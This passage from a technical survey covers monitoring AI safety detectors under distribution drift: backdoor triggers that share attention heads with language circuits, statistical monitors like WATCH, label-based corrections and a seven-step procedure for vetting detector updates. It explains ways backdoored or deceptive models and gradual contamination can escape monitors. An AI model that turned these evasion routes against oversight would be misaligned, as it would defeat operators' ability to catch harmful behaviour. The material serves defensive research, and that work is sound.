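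Lasnier and colleagues looked for the responsible attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They ran each model on English text followed by a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign continuation became. They then repeated this without a trigger, using heads' average outputs on text that was already in French or German. For each model and language, this gave a list of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and another for the language itself.

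The two lists had three to six heads in common, whereas two random lists would share almost none. The most important shared head also tended to produce similar outputs in both cases. For German, removing the shared heads made the continuation harder for the model to predict, with or without the trigger. For French, removing them had no clear effect in the two larger models, perhaps because those models were trained on so much French that they switch to it easily.

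Lasnier and colleagues suggest that methods that look for out-of-distribution activations may therefore miss some backdoors. If the trusted set contains French, a triggered switch to French could look like ordinary French to a Mahalanobis detector, and it would add little excess variance for an entropy score to detect. Functional attribution might have the same problem, because changing a shared head's parameters would disturb triggered and ordinary French together, and the correlation would stay high.

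But they did not test any detector, and their results suggest that one might still work. Between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the language list. The model also recognised the trigger within the first quarter of its layers, before the language heads acted, so a detector on those layers might catch it even if later layers look normal. Few trusted cases would combine English text with active French heads. A detector that tracks which features occur together could flag that combination, but it would also flag a student who asks in English for a French translation.

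Lasnier and colleagues also leave open whether the finding extends to harmful backdoors. The models could already switch languages, so the trigger only had to set off that ability. A harmful backdoor might work the same way if the model already has the harmful ability, or it might need its own circuits, which would be easier to detect.

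## What tests can say about whether drift is benign

Comparing new traffic with a trusted set can show that a group of cases is new, but someone then has to decide whether the group is harmless, because no statistical test can establish that from unlabelled data alone.

### Two worlds with the same data

In two hypothetical worlds, an operator records exactly the same activations before and after a change in traffic. In both, the new traffic contains a cluster that the trusted set lacks. The cluster comes from people who write in an unfamiliar dialect in the first world, the dialect world, and from a model that is deceiving its users in the second, the deception world.

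A rule that uses only these data has to treat the cluster the same way in both worlds. If it flags the cluster with probability q, the chance of a false alarm in the dialect world is q, and the chance of a miss in the deception world is 1 − q. The two chances sum to 1 for every rule, including a coin toss. More data of the same kind don't help, because they would also have the same distribution in both worlds. Worlds that differ slightly are nearly as hard to tell apart. If no event in the data is more than v more probable in one world than in the other, the two chances still sum to at least 1 − v.

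The operator still has to choose. Suppose it gives the deception world a probability π, and a miss costs C times as much as a false alarm. Flagging then has the lower expected cost when

π > 1 / (1 + C)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag the cluster whenever the probability of deception, π, is above about 0.1%. The activations can't change π, because they are equally probable with or without deception.

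The argument depends on what the detector records. Two worlds can match at one layer and differ at another, or differ in the parameters the model relies on, which functional attribution measures. Recording more can therefore separate some worlds that used to look alike. But the operator still needs some outside fact to tell which pattern is the harmful one. Such side information comes in several kinds:

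- **Labels.** A reviewer reads a sample of the cluster. If 300 cases chosen at random are all harmless, the operator can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the cluster is harmful. This fails if a deceptive answer looks ordinary to the reviewer.
- **Trusted cases.** If the operator already has checked examples of the dialect, it can test whether the cluster resembles them. An attacker can try to resemble them too.
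- **Known causes.** A launch in Vietnamese predicts when a new cluster should appear, where its users should be and what language they should write in. Malware requests in Vietnamese also fit that prediction.
- **Causal structure.** The operator may assume that users now ask different questions but that the right label for any given question hasn't changed. Testing this assumption usually takes labels.

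### Formal limits

Researchers have proved related limits for unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a learner has labelled data from an old setting and unlabelled data from a new one. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) examines when low error in the old setting guarantees low error in the new one, and notes that such a guarantee isn't always possible if the settings are far apart.

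Similar settings can be hard too. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem that Ben-David and Urner proved in 2012 about a deliberately easy problem. The old data cover the new data well, and a single labelled example from the new setting would be enough to find a classifier with no errors. Without that label, no learner can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if its two samples together contain fewer than

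√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × |X|)

examples, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For a trillion possible inputs and ε + δ = 0.1, this is about 894,000 examples. The theorem describes the worst case, and real prompts have structure that a learner can use. But it shows how much a single label can be worth.

Results are mixed for out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising cases from classes missing in training. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems, then observes that some of their conditions may not hold in practice and gives conditions under which learning is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turns several negative results into positive ones by using a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, under which the amount of data a learner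 needs can depend on the particular problem. An operator may therefore not know in advance how much data is enough. These positive results are also about recognising unfamiliar cases, which doesn't separate the dialect from the deception because both are equally unfamiliar.

### A running bet against the old data

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses labels and an assumption about causal structure. Its monitor watches a model that predicts a label from an input. The monitor adapts to some changes in the data and raises an alarm at others. In the paper's example, a hospital model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. If more young adults arrive, the model should still do well, because its training data included many of them. If the new patients are much older than any it was trained on, it may do badly. If a new microbe is especially severe in children,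 the relation between age and sepsis has changed, so the model will be wrong about patients it used to get right.

WATCH gives each case a strangeness score, such as the difference between the predicted and true labels. It ranks a new case among stored, labelled cases and turns the rank into a conformal p-value, much like the one Bashari and colleagues used for outliers. If 4 of 99 stored cases score higher than the new case, its p-value is a random number between 0.04 and 0.05. If new cases follow the same distribution as the stored ones, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

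A harmless change in the mix of inputs can upset this. Suppose a safety detector makes large errors on 2% of English prompts and 20% of Vietnamese ones, and the Vietnamese share rises from 10% of the stored prompts to 50% of the new ones. Large errors then rise from 3.8% of prompts to 11%, which produces too many small p-values. To correct for this, WATCH weights each stored case by

w(x) = g(x) / f(x)

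where f(x) is how common the input x used to be and g(x) how common it is now. Stored Vietnamese prompts get a weight of 5 and English ones a weight of 0.56. This raises the weighted share of large errors among the stored prompts to 11%, and the p-values spread evenly again. WATCH estimates these weights with a classifier, as Leong's method did.

WATCH then places a running bet against the claim that the p-values are evenly spread. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each case by

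h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values really are evenly spread and independent, the average multiplier is 1 for every choice of ε, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long the monitor runs. Statisticians call a running total of this kind a conformal test martingale.

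A second martingale uses only the inputs and scores each one by its distance to its nearest neighbour. WATCH starts reweighting when this martingale grows large, and it uses both martingales to diagnose the drift.

| Input statistic | Main statistic | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No change |
| High | Low | The inputs changed, and reweighting corrected for it |
| High | High | The inputs changed too much for reweighting to correct |
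| Low | High | The relation between inputs and labels changed |

### What WATCH caught and what it let pass

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on data about medical spending, bike rentals and superconductors. In the tests of benign drift, the mix of inputs changed after 500 of 3,000 cases. An ordinary conformal martingale raised unnecessary alarms, while WATCH adapted and raised none. On small photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when brightness increased mildly or moderately, but it did when the increase was severe.

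They also changed the relation between inputs and labels, and compared WATCH with an earlier method that tracks the model's errors directly. Both methods had the same limit on false alarms. The table shows the average number of cases before an alarm.

| Data | WATCH | Tracking errors directly |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

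Whether WATCH treats a change as benign also depends on the classifier that estimates the weights. In one synthetic test, WATCH adapted when the classifier was a neural network, which separated old from new inputs well. It raised an alarm on the same data when the classifier was a logistic regression, which couldn't separate them. After WATCH starts to adapt, it reuses one set of stored cases, so its false-alarm guarantee requires a set large enough for the set's scores to match the true distribution.

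For a safety detector, the main obstacle is getting labels. A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, but an operator who labelled 1,000 random prompts in the Vietnamese example would find 0.3 malware requests on average.

The bet is also slow to detect rare anomalies. Suppose every anomaly has a p-value near 0 and normal cases have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bettor who always uses ε = −1 gains 50% on each anomaly but typically loses about 4% on each normal case, so the wealth grows only if more than about 10% of cases are anomalies. WATCH spreads its wealth over several bets, which helps. But even with the best fixed ε, fractional values included, the wealth would take about 31,000 cases to reach 100 if 1% of them were anomalies, and about 34 million if 0.03% were. A bet designed for very small p-values would detect them faster.

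WATCH treats unchanged error rates on each kind of input as evidence that a shift is harmless. In a safety setting, some alarming changes meet this criterion. Suppose the detector has always missed half of the prompts that use a certain jailbreak, and the jailbreak grows from 0.1% of traffic to 5%. The missed prompts rise from 0.05% of traffic to 2.5%. With accurate weights, WATCH gives the stored examples of the jailbreak 50 times their former weight, finds that the errors are about as common as expected, and raises no alarm. A deceptive answer can also escape notice if reviewers and the detector both label it harmless, because it then gets a low strangeness score.

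### Estimating the error of a model that keeps adapting

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, try to monitor, without labels for the new data, a classifier that updates its own weights, as TENT does. Their monitor uses labelled examples to estimate an upper limit on the classifier's error before deployment. It also estimates a lower limit on the classifier's average error since then, and raises an alarm when this lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance.

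The lower limit comes from the classifier's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability of its preferred class. A case counts as uncertain if this value exceeds a threshold. For ordinary classification errors, the limit is

error since deployment ≥ share of new cases that are uncertain − share of old cases that were uncertain but correct

If 30% of new cases are uncertain, and 4% of old cases were uncertain but correct, the monitor's lower bound on the new error rate is 26%, minus an allowance for sampling error. This bound is valid only if the share of new cases that are uncertain but correct is no more than 4% plus the share of new cases that are confident but wrong.

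Schirmer and colleagues tested several adaptation methods on photographs, yearbook portraits and satellite images. They used 1,000 labelled old examples, an error tolerance of five percentage points, and a 20% limit on the chance of a false alarm. On photographs with heavy noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every method. It raised no alarm on ordinary photographs or on satellite images whose error rose but stayed within the tolerance.

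It also caught a collapse that the researchers caused by making TENT's updates far too large, after which the classifier put every image in the same class. The monitor probably caught this because it runs each updated classifier on the labelled old examples again to reset the uncertainty threshold, and a collapsed classifier fails on those too. An update that only hides a new kind of attack would leave the classifier's results on the old examples unchanged.

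The assumption held in most of the tests after the first few steps, but the researchers needed labels for the new data to check it. For methods that adapt only a classifier's last layer, uncertainty was unreliable and the monitor missed severe drift. Replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class prototype (a typical example of a class) gave a tighter limit.

The monitor uses the classifier's confidence to judge whether drift is harmless. If the classifier confidently labels a new kind of malware request harmless, the share of uncertain cases and the estimated error both stay low. Confident mistakes make it easier to satisfy the assumption behind the guarantee against false alarms, so that guarantee can hold while the monitor misses the failure. The monitor can also miss failures if its tolerance is too large. If a million prompts include 300 malware requests, missing all of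 them adds 0.03 percentage points to the error rate, far below a tolerance of five points.

### Limiting misses with fresh labels

An operator with labelled harmful cases can control the share it misses directly. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a monitor that checks a reply while the language model is still writing it. A separate model, the verifier, keeps estimating the probability that the reply is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm when the estimate falls below a threshold. To limit misses, the operator tries thresholds on n labelled unsafe replies and accepts one that misses k of them only if

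(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable miss rate. With 99 unsafe replies and a limit of 5%, the threshold may miss four. With fewer than 19, no threshold qualifies. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled replies, and a stricter version that holds for nearly every set usually needs more labels.

In tests on mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant a wrong answer, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false-alarm rate was high when that limit was low. Other tests limited false alarms instead, and the share of unsafe replies caught depended on the verifier. A verifier trained for the task caught nearly all of them, while Llama Guard caught less than 80% in conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful answers.

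This method doesn't test whether drift is benign. It assumes that the labelled replies come from the same distribution as the replies it will monitor, so the operator has to label a new sample after the data change. The limit on misses covers only unsafe replies like those in the sample. The labels are the method's evidence that a reply is harmless, so a reply that deceives the labellers counts as safe.

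### Correcting clusters one at a time

Chen and colleagues used labels to correct their cluster-based detector for new kinds of harmless data. The detector relies on local sparsity, the tendency of similar inputs to activate the same few SAE features. It sorts safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and measures distances using only the features that fire most often on safe data.

A single threshold suits these clusters badly. On Llama 3 8B, a threshold that flagged 5% of safe cases overall flagged none in 71 of the 98 clusters with enough safe cases to count, and more than half in seven others. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the score s(x) with

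g(x) = a × s(x) + b

where a and b depend on the cluster. A logistic regression fits them to the labelled cases in each cluster and pulls them towards shared values when a cluster has few labels. Because a and b differ between clusters, the correction can move a cluster of harmless prompts below a cluster of harmful ones.

The new harmless data in their test came from sentence-completion questions and from conversations in which people asked for help. Before the correction, the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the harmless cases, depending on the model, and caught at most 30% of the unsafe ones. Afterwards, it flagged at most 4.1% of the harmless cases and caught between 68% and 98% of the unsafe ones. But the correction used labels for 1% of each kind, or about 3,100 unsafe cases and 540 harmless ones. With around ten labelled cases of each kind, the smallest samples tested, it gave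 an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89, still better than no correction on every model.

The correction worked because the two kinds of data fell into different clusters. On each model, two to nine clusters held half of the unsafe cases and one to three held half of the new harmless ones, with no overlap. Some of this separation may come from the style of the benchmarks, since the unsafe data included jailbreaks written by algorithms. The labelled unsafe cases also came from the same collections as the test cases, so the experiment doesn't show how well the corrected detector finds new kinds of harm.

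After the correction, a case looks harmless if it falls in a cluster where the labelled cases were mostly harmless. A malware request can pass this way, and Vietnamese malware requests might well share a cluster with Vietnamese homework. If the operator labelled a random 540 of the 60,000 flagged prompts, it would find about three malware requests. With so few, the correction would probably lower the scores of the whole cluster. The fitted value of *a* can even be negative, which reverses the order within a cluster. This helps if the known unsafe cases lie closer to the centre than the safe ones, but a new kind of attack far from the centre would then look especially safe.

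### Explaining drift before adapting to it

Computer security researchers faced this problem earlier, because malware and ordinary network traffic keep changing. *CADE*, which Yang, Guo and colleagues published in 2021, learns a space in which training samples of the same class lie close together and flags new samples that lie far from every class. For each flagged sample, it looks for a small set of features that explain the distance, so that an analyst can see why the sample looks new before anyone retrains the classifier.

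In 2023, Han, Wang and colleagues introduced OWAD, a system for detectors trained only on normal data. It tests whether the detector's outputs have shifted and selects the cases that best explain the shift. An analyst checks only those cases, which reduces the labelling work, and OWAD then adapts the detector.

Both systems rely on an analyst's judgement as evidence that drift is harmless, so suspicious drift can pass if the analyst never sees it or accepts an explanation that is true but incomplete. CADE doesn't flag an attack that lies close to a familiar class. OWAD favours cases that explain much of the shift, so in the Vietnamese example the analyst might read only homework questions. If the analyst did see a malware request, "the prompt is in Vietnamese" would correctly explain why it looked new. The analyst would be more likely to notice what else is unusual about the request by comparing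 it with other Vietnamese prompts instead of the old English ones.

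## A procedure for adapting without losing detection

Operators can't prove from unlabelled data that drift is harmless, but they can control which data an update uses, which cases people read, and when to refuse the update. The seven steps below are a proposal that combines findings from separate studies, and nobody has tested them together.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) reports the closest test so far, of a maintenance loop for safety classifiers. When a monitor raises an alarm, the operator gets labels for 300 recent cases, refits a small set of probes that correct the classifier, and tests the refit on another 300 labelled cases. The operator deploys the refit only if the share of harmful cases it catches is no more than five percentage points below the level before the drift, and the share of harmless cases it blocks is no more than five points above.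 Otherwise the operator gets more labels, up to a limit. Of 100 simulated episodes, each with a new category of harm, 79 ended in an accepted refit, and the median number of labels used was 600. The labels came from a language model applying a written policy, and the full loop ran on only one classifier.

| Step | Inputs | Decision rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the original detector frozen | The detector as first fitted | Score all traffic with both detectors, and start every update from the original | Running a second detector |
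| 2. Hold new data back | Recent prompts and their original scores | Wait a week, and leave flagged prompts out of the fitting data until a reviewer clears their group | Slower adaptation |
| 3. Explain the drift | Each prompt's language, topic, format and model version | Investigate any group with more flags than the recorded causes predict | Keeping logs and reading a sample |
| 4. Review disagreements | Prompts that the original flags and the candidate passes | Reject the candidate if a random sample contains too many harmful cases | Reviewers' time |
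| 5. Re-score canaries | Known harmful cases | Reject if the candidate catches too few of those the original caught | Collecting and replacing cases |
| 6. Limit total movement | Both detectors' results on the same cases | Reject if this update, or the total change since the original, is too large | Losing some useful updates |
| 7. Decide by fixed rules | The results of steps 3 to 6 | Accept only if every check passes, and restore the old detector if a later check fails | Delay, and storing old versions |

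### Keeping the original and delaying new data

An operator who compares each detector only with the previous one can lose track of what was originally normal. Sandoval and Topcu ran five chains of attack campaigns, and after each accepted repair they added that campaign to the monitor's reference traffic. In the longest chain, attack material grew to more than half of the reference. Two chains ended with a campaign that raised no alarm. Because only an alarm triggers labelling, nobody could tell whether those two campaigns were harmless.

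A frozen detector avoids this problem because new data can't change it. It still misses whatever it missed at the start. A new model version also changes the detector's inputs, so the operator must reset the detector's threshold on stored benign prompts before using it for comparison.

The delay in step 2 allows time for evidence about a prompt to arrive, such as a user report or the discovery of a new jailbreak. Leaving flagged prompts out of the update also protects it directly. Ardic and Koyuncu (2026), in *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?*, simulated radio receivers that learn the background signal and raise an alarm when an unauthorised transmitter appears. A receiver that learned from every measurement stopped raising the alarm after about 150 measurements, although the transmitter stayed on for 800. One that excluded suspicious measurements kept its alarm on throughout, but its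 estimate of the background became outdated, and it needed about 306 measurements to recover after the transmitter stopped.

Some contamination gets past this kind of gate. When the transmitter raised its power gradually over 1,200 measurements, every version of the receiver absorbed the signal in every run. A gate that checked only a running average let in 99.6% of contaminated measurements when they came one at a time, compared with 8.6% when they came in runs of 100. Adding a test of each measurement greatly reduced the damage from short bursts. An operator could likewise screen individual prompts as well as weekly averages.

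*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports a similar failure in forecasting models. Sustained contamination defeated the gate, and on some datasets the gated models were often the worst affected. A week's delay helps little against an attack that lasts for months, unless someone identifies it in that time.

### Explaining drift by recorded causes

The operator can predict some drift from its records, such as extra flags in a new language after launching in that language. Step 3 compares the expected and observed numbers of flags for each language, topic, prompt format and model version. Any excess that the records don't explain goes to a reviewer.

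*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) gives a statistical version of this idea. It describes normal data as a mixture of named groups, so an alarm can show which group the new data left and how far they moved. It also measures how much of the new data no group explains. The simplest measure counts points more than three standard deviations from every group's centre. Above nine dimensions, nearly every normal point is that far out, and this measure did no better than chance in tests with 36 and 64 dimensions.

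Breaking the traffic into groups matters because an overall measure can hide a small change in harmful content. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) monitored online comments for changes in general wording, attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, and the toxicity it predicted and missed. The more specific monitors detected risks that the measure of general wording did not. But measuring missed toxicity directly requires labels, which an operator may not have yet.

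Step 3 misses harmful prompts that share a harmless cause, such as malware requests in the new language.

### Reading what only the original flags

An update that removes false alarms must stop flagging some prompts that the original detector flagged. Any anomaly that the original caught and the candidate misses is among these prompts, so step 4 involves searching them. *RADE* (2026) recommends a similar check for AI systems in general. It measures how often two successive versions choose different outcomes for the same request, and treats the disagreements as cases to inspect.

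A high disagreement rate is not a reason to reject an update. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) point out that if the right answers have reversed, a correct new detector will disagree with the outdated one on almost every case. Someone has to read the cases to find out which is right.

The sample should be random within each language, topic or cluster. Chen and colleagues found that unsafe cases concentrate in a few clusters, which a small sample of all disagreements could easily miss. Choosing only the cases that look most suspicious is also risky. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single signal predicts everywhere which questions a language model will answer correctly before an update and wrongly after it.

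The reviewers' labels can then improve the next candidate. Xin and colleagues retrained their classifier on a labelled mix of toxic comments it was likely to miss, harmless ones it was likely to flag, and uncertain ones. On a hate-speech dataset unlike the original training data, the share of toxic comments it caught rose from 71% to 85%. This mix worked better than a random, balanced sample.

Anomalies that both detectors pass never reach the reviewer. Leong tested a second classifier on 49 harmful inputs that an attack had gotten past the first. It caught 37, so 12 passed both. Two versions of the same detector would probably miss more of the same inputs than Leong's two different classifiers did.

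### How many canaries an operator needs

Suppose a canary set has 60 cases and the original detector catches 80% of them. The standard error of that rate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 60) = 0.052

or about five percentage points. A fall to 70% is therefore only about two standard errors, even if the operator knows that the old rate was exactly 80%. If it measures the old and new rates on separate sets of 60, the standard error of the difference is nearly eight points, and a 10-point fall could easily be chance.

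Scoring the same canaries with both detectors makes the comparison more precise, because most canaries get the same result from both and only those whose result changes help show which detector is better. Suppose the candidate misses seven canaries that the original caught and catches one that the original missed, so the number caught falls from 48 to 42. If the detectors were equally good, each of these eight changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the chance of at least seven losses would be 3.5%. Sadeghian and colleagues use this kind of comparison, called McNemar's test, before a retrained model can replace the old one.

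The next table gives the number of canaries needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For paired scoring, it assumes that the candidate also gains 2% of the canaries.

| Fall in catch rate | Separate sets, cases in each | Same set scored by both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 230 | 85 |
| 5 points | 860 | 220 |
| 2 points | 5,130 | 930 |

An operator needs this many cases for each kind of harm it wants to check separately. With ten kinds and paired scoring, detecting a 5-point fall in any of them takes about 2,200 cases in total.

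Sandoval and Topcu's acceptance test used too few samples to enforce its limit reliably. It allowed the catch rate to fall by up to five points, but the measured rate had a standard error of three to seven points. With a standard error of five points, a refit that really loses 10 points passes about 16% of the time. If an operator tries four such refits on independent samples, the chance that at least one passes is about half.

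Reusing a canary set causes another problem. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) shows that once results on a test set decide which models go live, later models depend on that set and the original statistical guarantee no longer holds. The operator then needs fresh cases or a stricter standard of evidence. *RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent set, so that updates can be compared, and a fresh set, which is harder to overfit.

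Canaries cover only known kinds of harm, and they protect only while attackers don't know them. In Shire and Kim's experiments, canaries revealed detection losses that checks without labels had missed. But catching every canary is no evidence that a detector would catch a jailbreak nobody has recognised yet.

### Limits on one update and on all updates

If the approval rule lets each update catch up to two percentage points less than the detector it replaces, ten updates can reduce an 80% catch rate to 60%. In drug development, this problem is called bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated it for medical software and found that it occurred regularly when the approval rule had no guaranteed error rate. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that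 earlier methods with such guarantees assume that the data never drift.

Comparing every candidate with the original prevents the losses from adding up. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, also allows the operator to replace the reference when it becomes too old. Each replacement must pass a "bridge test" against the previous reference on fresh data. If a candidate may lose at most ε against the current reference, and bridge test k allows a loss of ρ_k, the total loss since the original is at most

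ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K

If ε is three points and each of four replacements adds one point, the limit is seven points. The sum holds only if all the tests use the same measure and the same kind of traffic. A loss that affects only a new language doesn't count towards the sum.

*Where Did the Update Go?* proposes a different limit. The operator declares in advance which inputs an update should affect, such as prompts in the new language, and measures the share of decisions that change on all other inputs. On inputs that no update was declared to affect, the total share of decisions changed since the original detector is at most the sum of these measured shares. If each update changes 1% of decisions on other inputs, the bound becomes useless after about 100 updates. It also gives no protection on the declared inputs, where an update intended for a new language can hide anomalies in that language.

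### Accepting, rejecting and rolling back

The operator should set its limits before it sees the candidate's results. Otherwise, a week of complaints about false alarms could persuade it to accept a loss it would have refused earlier. Lonkar requires setting limits in advance and treats an inconclusive test as a reason to keep the current system.

A candidate that passes the checks can still fail in use. Sadeghian and colleagues first send 20% of traffic to a retrained model, then all of it, and keep the old model ready in case they need to switch back. A silent trial is safer for a safety detector, because the candidate scores live prompts while the current detector still decides which ones to flag.

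Removing the trial improved Sadeghian and colleagues' overall score on 11 of 13 data streams when one retraining was penalized no more than one wrong prediction. With heavier retraining penalties, the full method beat each of three simple policies on four streams, but only within a limited range of penalties. The score weights all errors equally, so an operator that considers a missed malware request much worse than a false alarm has more reason to keep the trial.

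Rollback can also fail. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that about 80% of rollbacks succeeded in tests with embodied agents, which act through sensors and motors. Restoring a detector should be easier than restoring a robot, but it can't undo the effects of harmful prompts that already passed. The operator should practise the rollback and re-score everything the failed detector passed. The operator may also need to wait before the next attempt. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) includes such waiting periods and a fixed budget for labels.

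### One update from start to finish

Suppose an operator collects 100,000 prompts during the week it launches in a new language, and 8,000 of them are in that language. The prompts include 200 anomalies, half of them in the new language. The flag counts below are assumed for illustration.

| Group | Prompts | Original flags | Candidate flags | Only the original flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, familiar languages | 91,900 | 919 | 919 | 92 |
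| Anomalous, familiar languages | 100 | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Benign, new language | 7,900 | 3,160 | 158 | 3,002 |
| Anomalous, new language | 100 | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 100,000 | 4,249 | 1,192 | 3,149 |

The candidate catches 115 anomalies, down from 170 with the original. The flag rate alone, which falls from 4.2% to 1.2%, would make the update look successful. The operator can see which flags disappeared because it kept the original running (step 1).

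Holding back the flagged prompts (step 2) leaves 95,751 for the update to learn from. Only 30 of these (0.03%) are anomalies, so contamination has little effect in this example. The remaining prompts also include 4,740 harmless ones in the new language, from which the candidate learns that the language is normal. It then misses 50 more anomalies in that language, because their high scores came partly from the language itself.

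Grouping the flags by language (step 3) reveals the anomalies in familiar languages. At the usual rate of 1%, the operator expects 920 flags among those 92,000 prompts but sees 999. The excess of 79 is about 2.6 standard deviations. If a reviewer reads 100 of the 999 flagged prompts, about eight will be anomalies. With 40 anomalies instead of 100, the excess would be only about one standard deviation and easy to dismiss.

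The 90 flagged anomalies in the new language are still hidden, because the launch seems to explain all 3,250 flags there. In step 4, the operator reviews all 97 disagreements from familiar languages, which include five anomalies, and a random 300 of the 3,052 from the new language, which should include about five of these hidden anomalies. The chance that the 300 contain none is about 0.5%. If the operator finds exactly five in that sample, they can estimate that the update would release roughly 15 to 120 anomalies in the new language.

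By this point, reviewers have received at most 497 prompts, which take about 17 hours to review at two minutes each. A random sample of 497 prompts from all the traffic would contain one anomaly on average.

In familiar languages, the catch rate falls from 80% to 75%, so the operator would need about 220 canaries to have a good chance of noticing (step 5). In the new language, it falls from 90% to 40%, which English canaries alone would not reveal. If the operator had translated just 20 canaries before the launch, the original would catch about 18 and the candidate about eight.

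The candidate stays within the limit on changes outside the new language (step 6). It passes 97 familiar-language prompts that the original flagged and flags 92 harmless ones that the original passed, so it changes about 0.2% of decisions on familiar-language prompts.

Suppose the operator's rules allow at most one anomaly in the sample of 300 and at most a five-point fall in detection of the translated canaries. The operator then rejects the candidate (step 7), adds the confirmed anomalies to its labelled data, and fits a new candidate, which it must test on a fresh sample. Meanwhile, the original detector keeps flagging about 3,000 harmless prompts a week that the rejected candidate would have passed. Another 30 anomalies pass both detectors, and only similar canaries or later discoveries could reveal them.

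### Review cost, stale detectors and the model's own drift

The number of prompts operators must review depends mainly on the number of groups and the required precision, and hardly at all on traffic volume. A sample of 300 is about as informative for three million released prompts as for 3,000. But finding rare harm takes larger samples. If one released prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including a harmful prompt.

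Another AI model could do most of the reading, but the operator has to check its judgement. Lonkar simulated an evaluator that overrated updates. An approval rule that used its ratings without checking them accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs. A second rule, which first measured the evaluator's bias on separate data, accepted no harmful updates. But the second rule needed a lot of data. Even with 5,000 test cases and 5,000 bias checks for each measure, it accepted only 66% of the beneficial updates.

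Frozen detectors also get worse over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of labelled prompts and found that its performance declined over the next nine months. Retraining the detector on its own confident predictions suited gradual drift, but according to the paper, this would probably work badly when an entirely new technique appears. The paper therefore adds a separate monitor that checks whether a suspected jailbreak gets a model to produce harmful answers, a test that doesn't depend on familiar wording.

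Once an update has passed, the frozen detector serves mainly as a point of comparison, so it can go out of date without blocking users. If it flags nearly every prompt in a new language, it no longer helps to choose cases in that language. After a bridge test, the operator can use a later, carefully reviewed version as the reference for that language and keep the original for other languages.

Drift that comes from the monitored model itself is harder to handle. A new version may change the activations in every conversation, so "new model version" is a true explanation for all the drift, including any new deception. Lonkar describes a related risk with self-modifying agents, whose changes can affect the evidence people later use to judge those changes.

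An operator can reduce this risk by running the same stored prompts through both versions of the model, so that a change in traffic can't explain any differences between them. The operator can also prevent the model from choosing the fitting data, seeing the canaries or reviewing its own cases, and can plant a known backdoor in a copy of the new version to test whether the adapted detector still recognises hidden behaviour. None of these measures helps if every version has deceived people in the same way from the start, because the stored examples of normal behaviour would contain the deception and the original detector would have learned to accept it.
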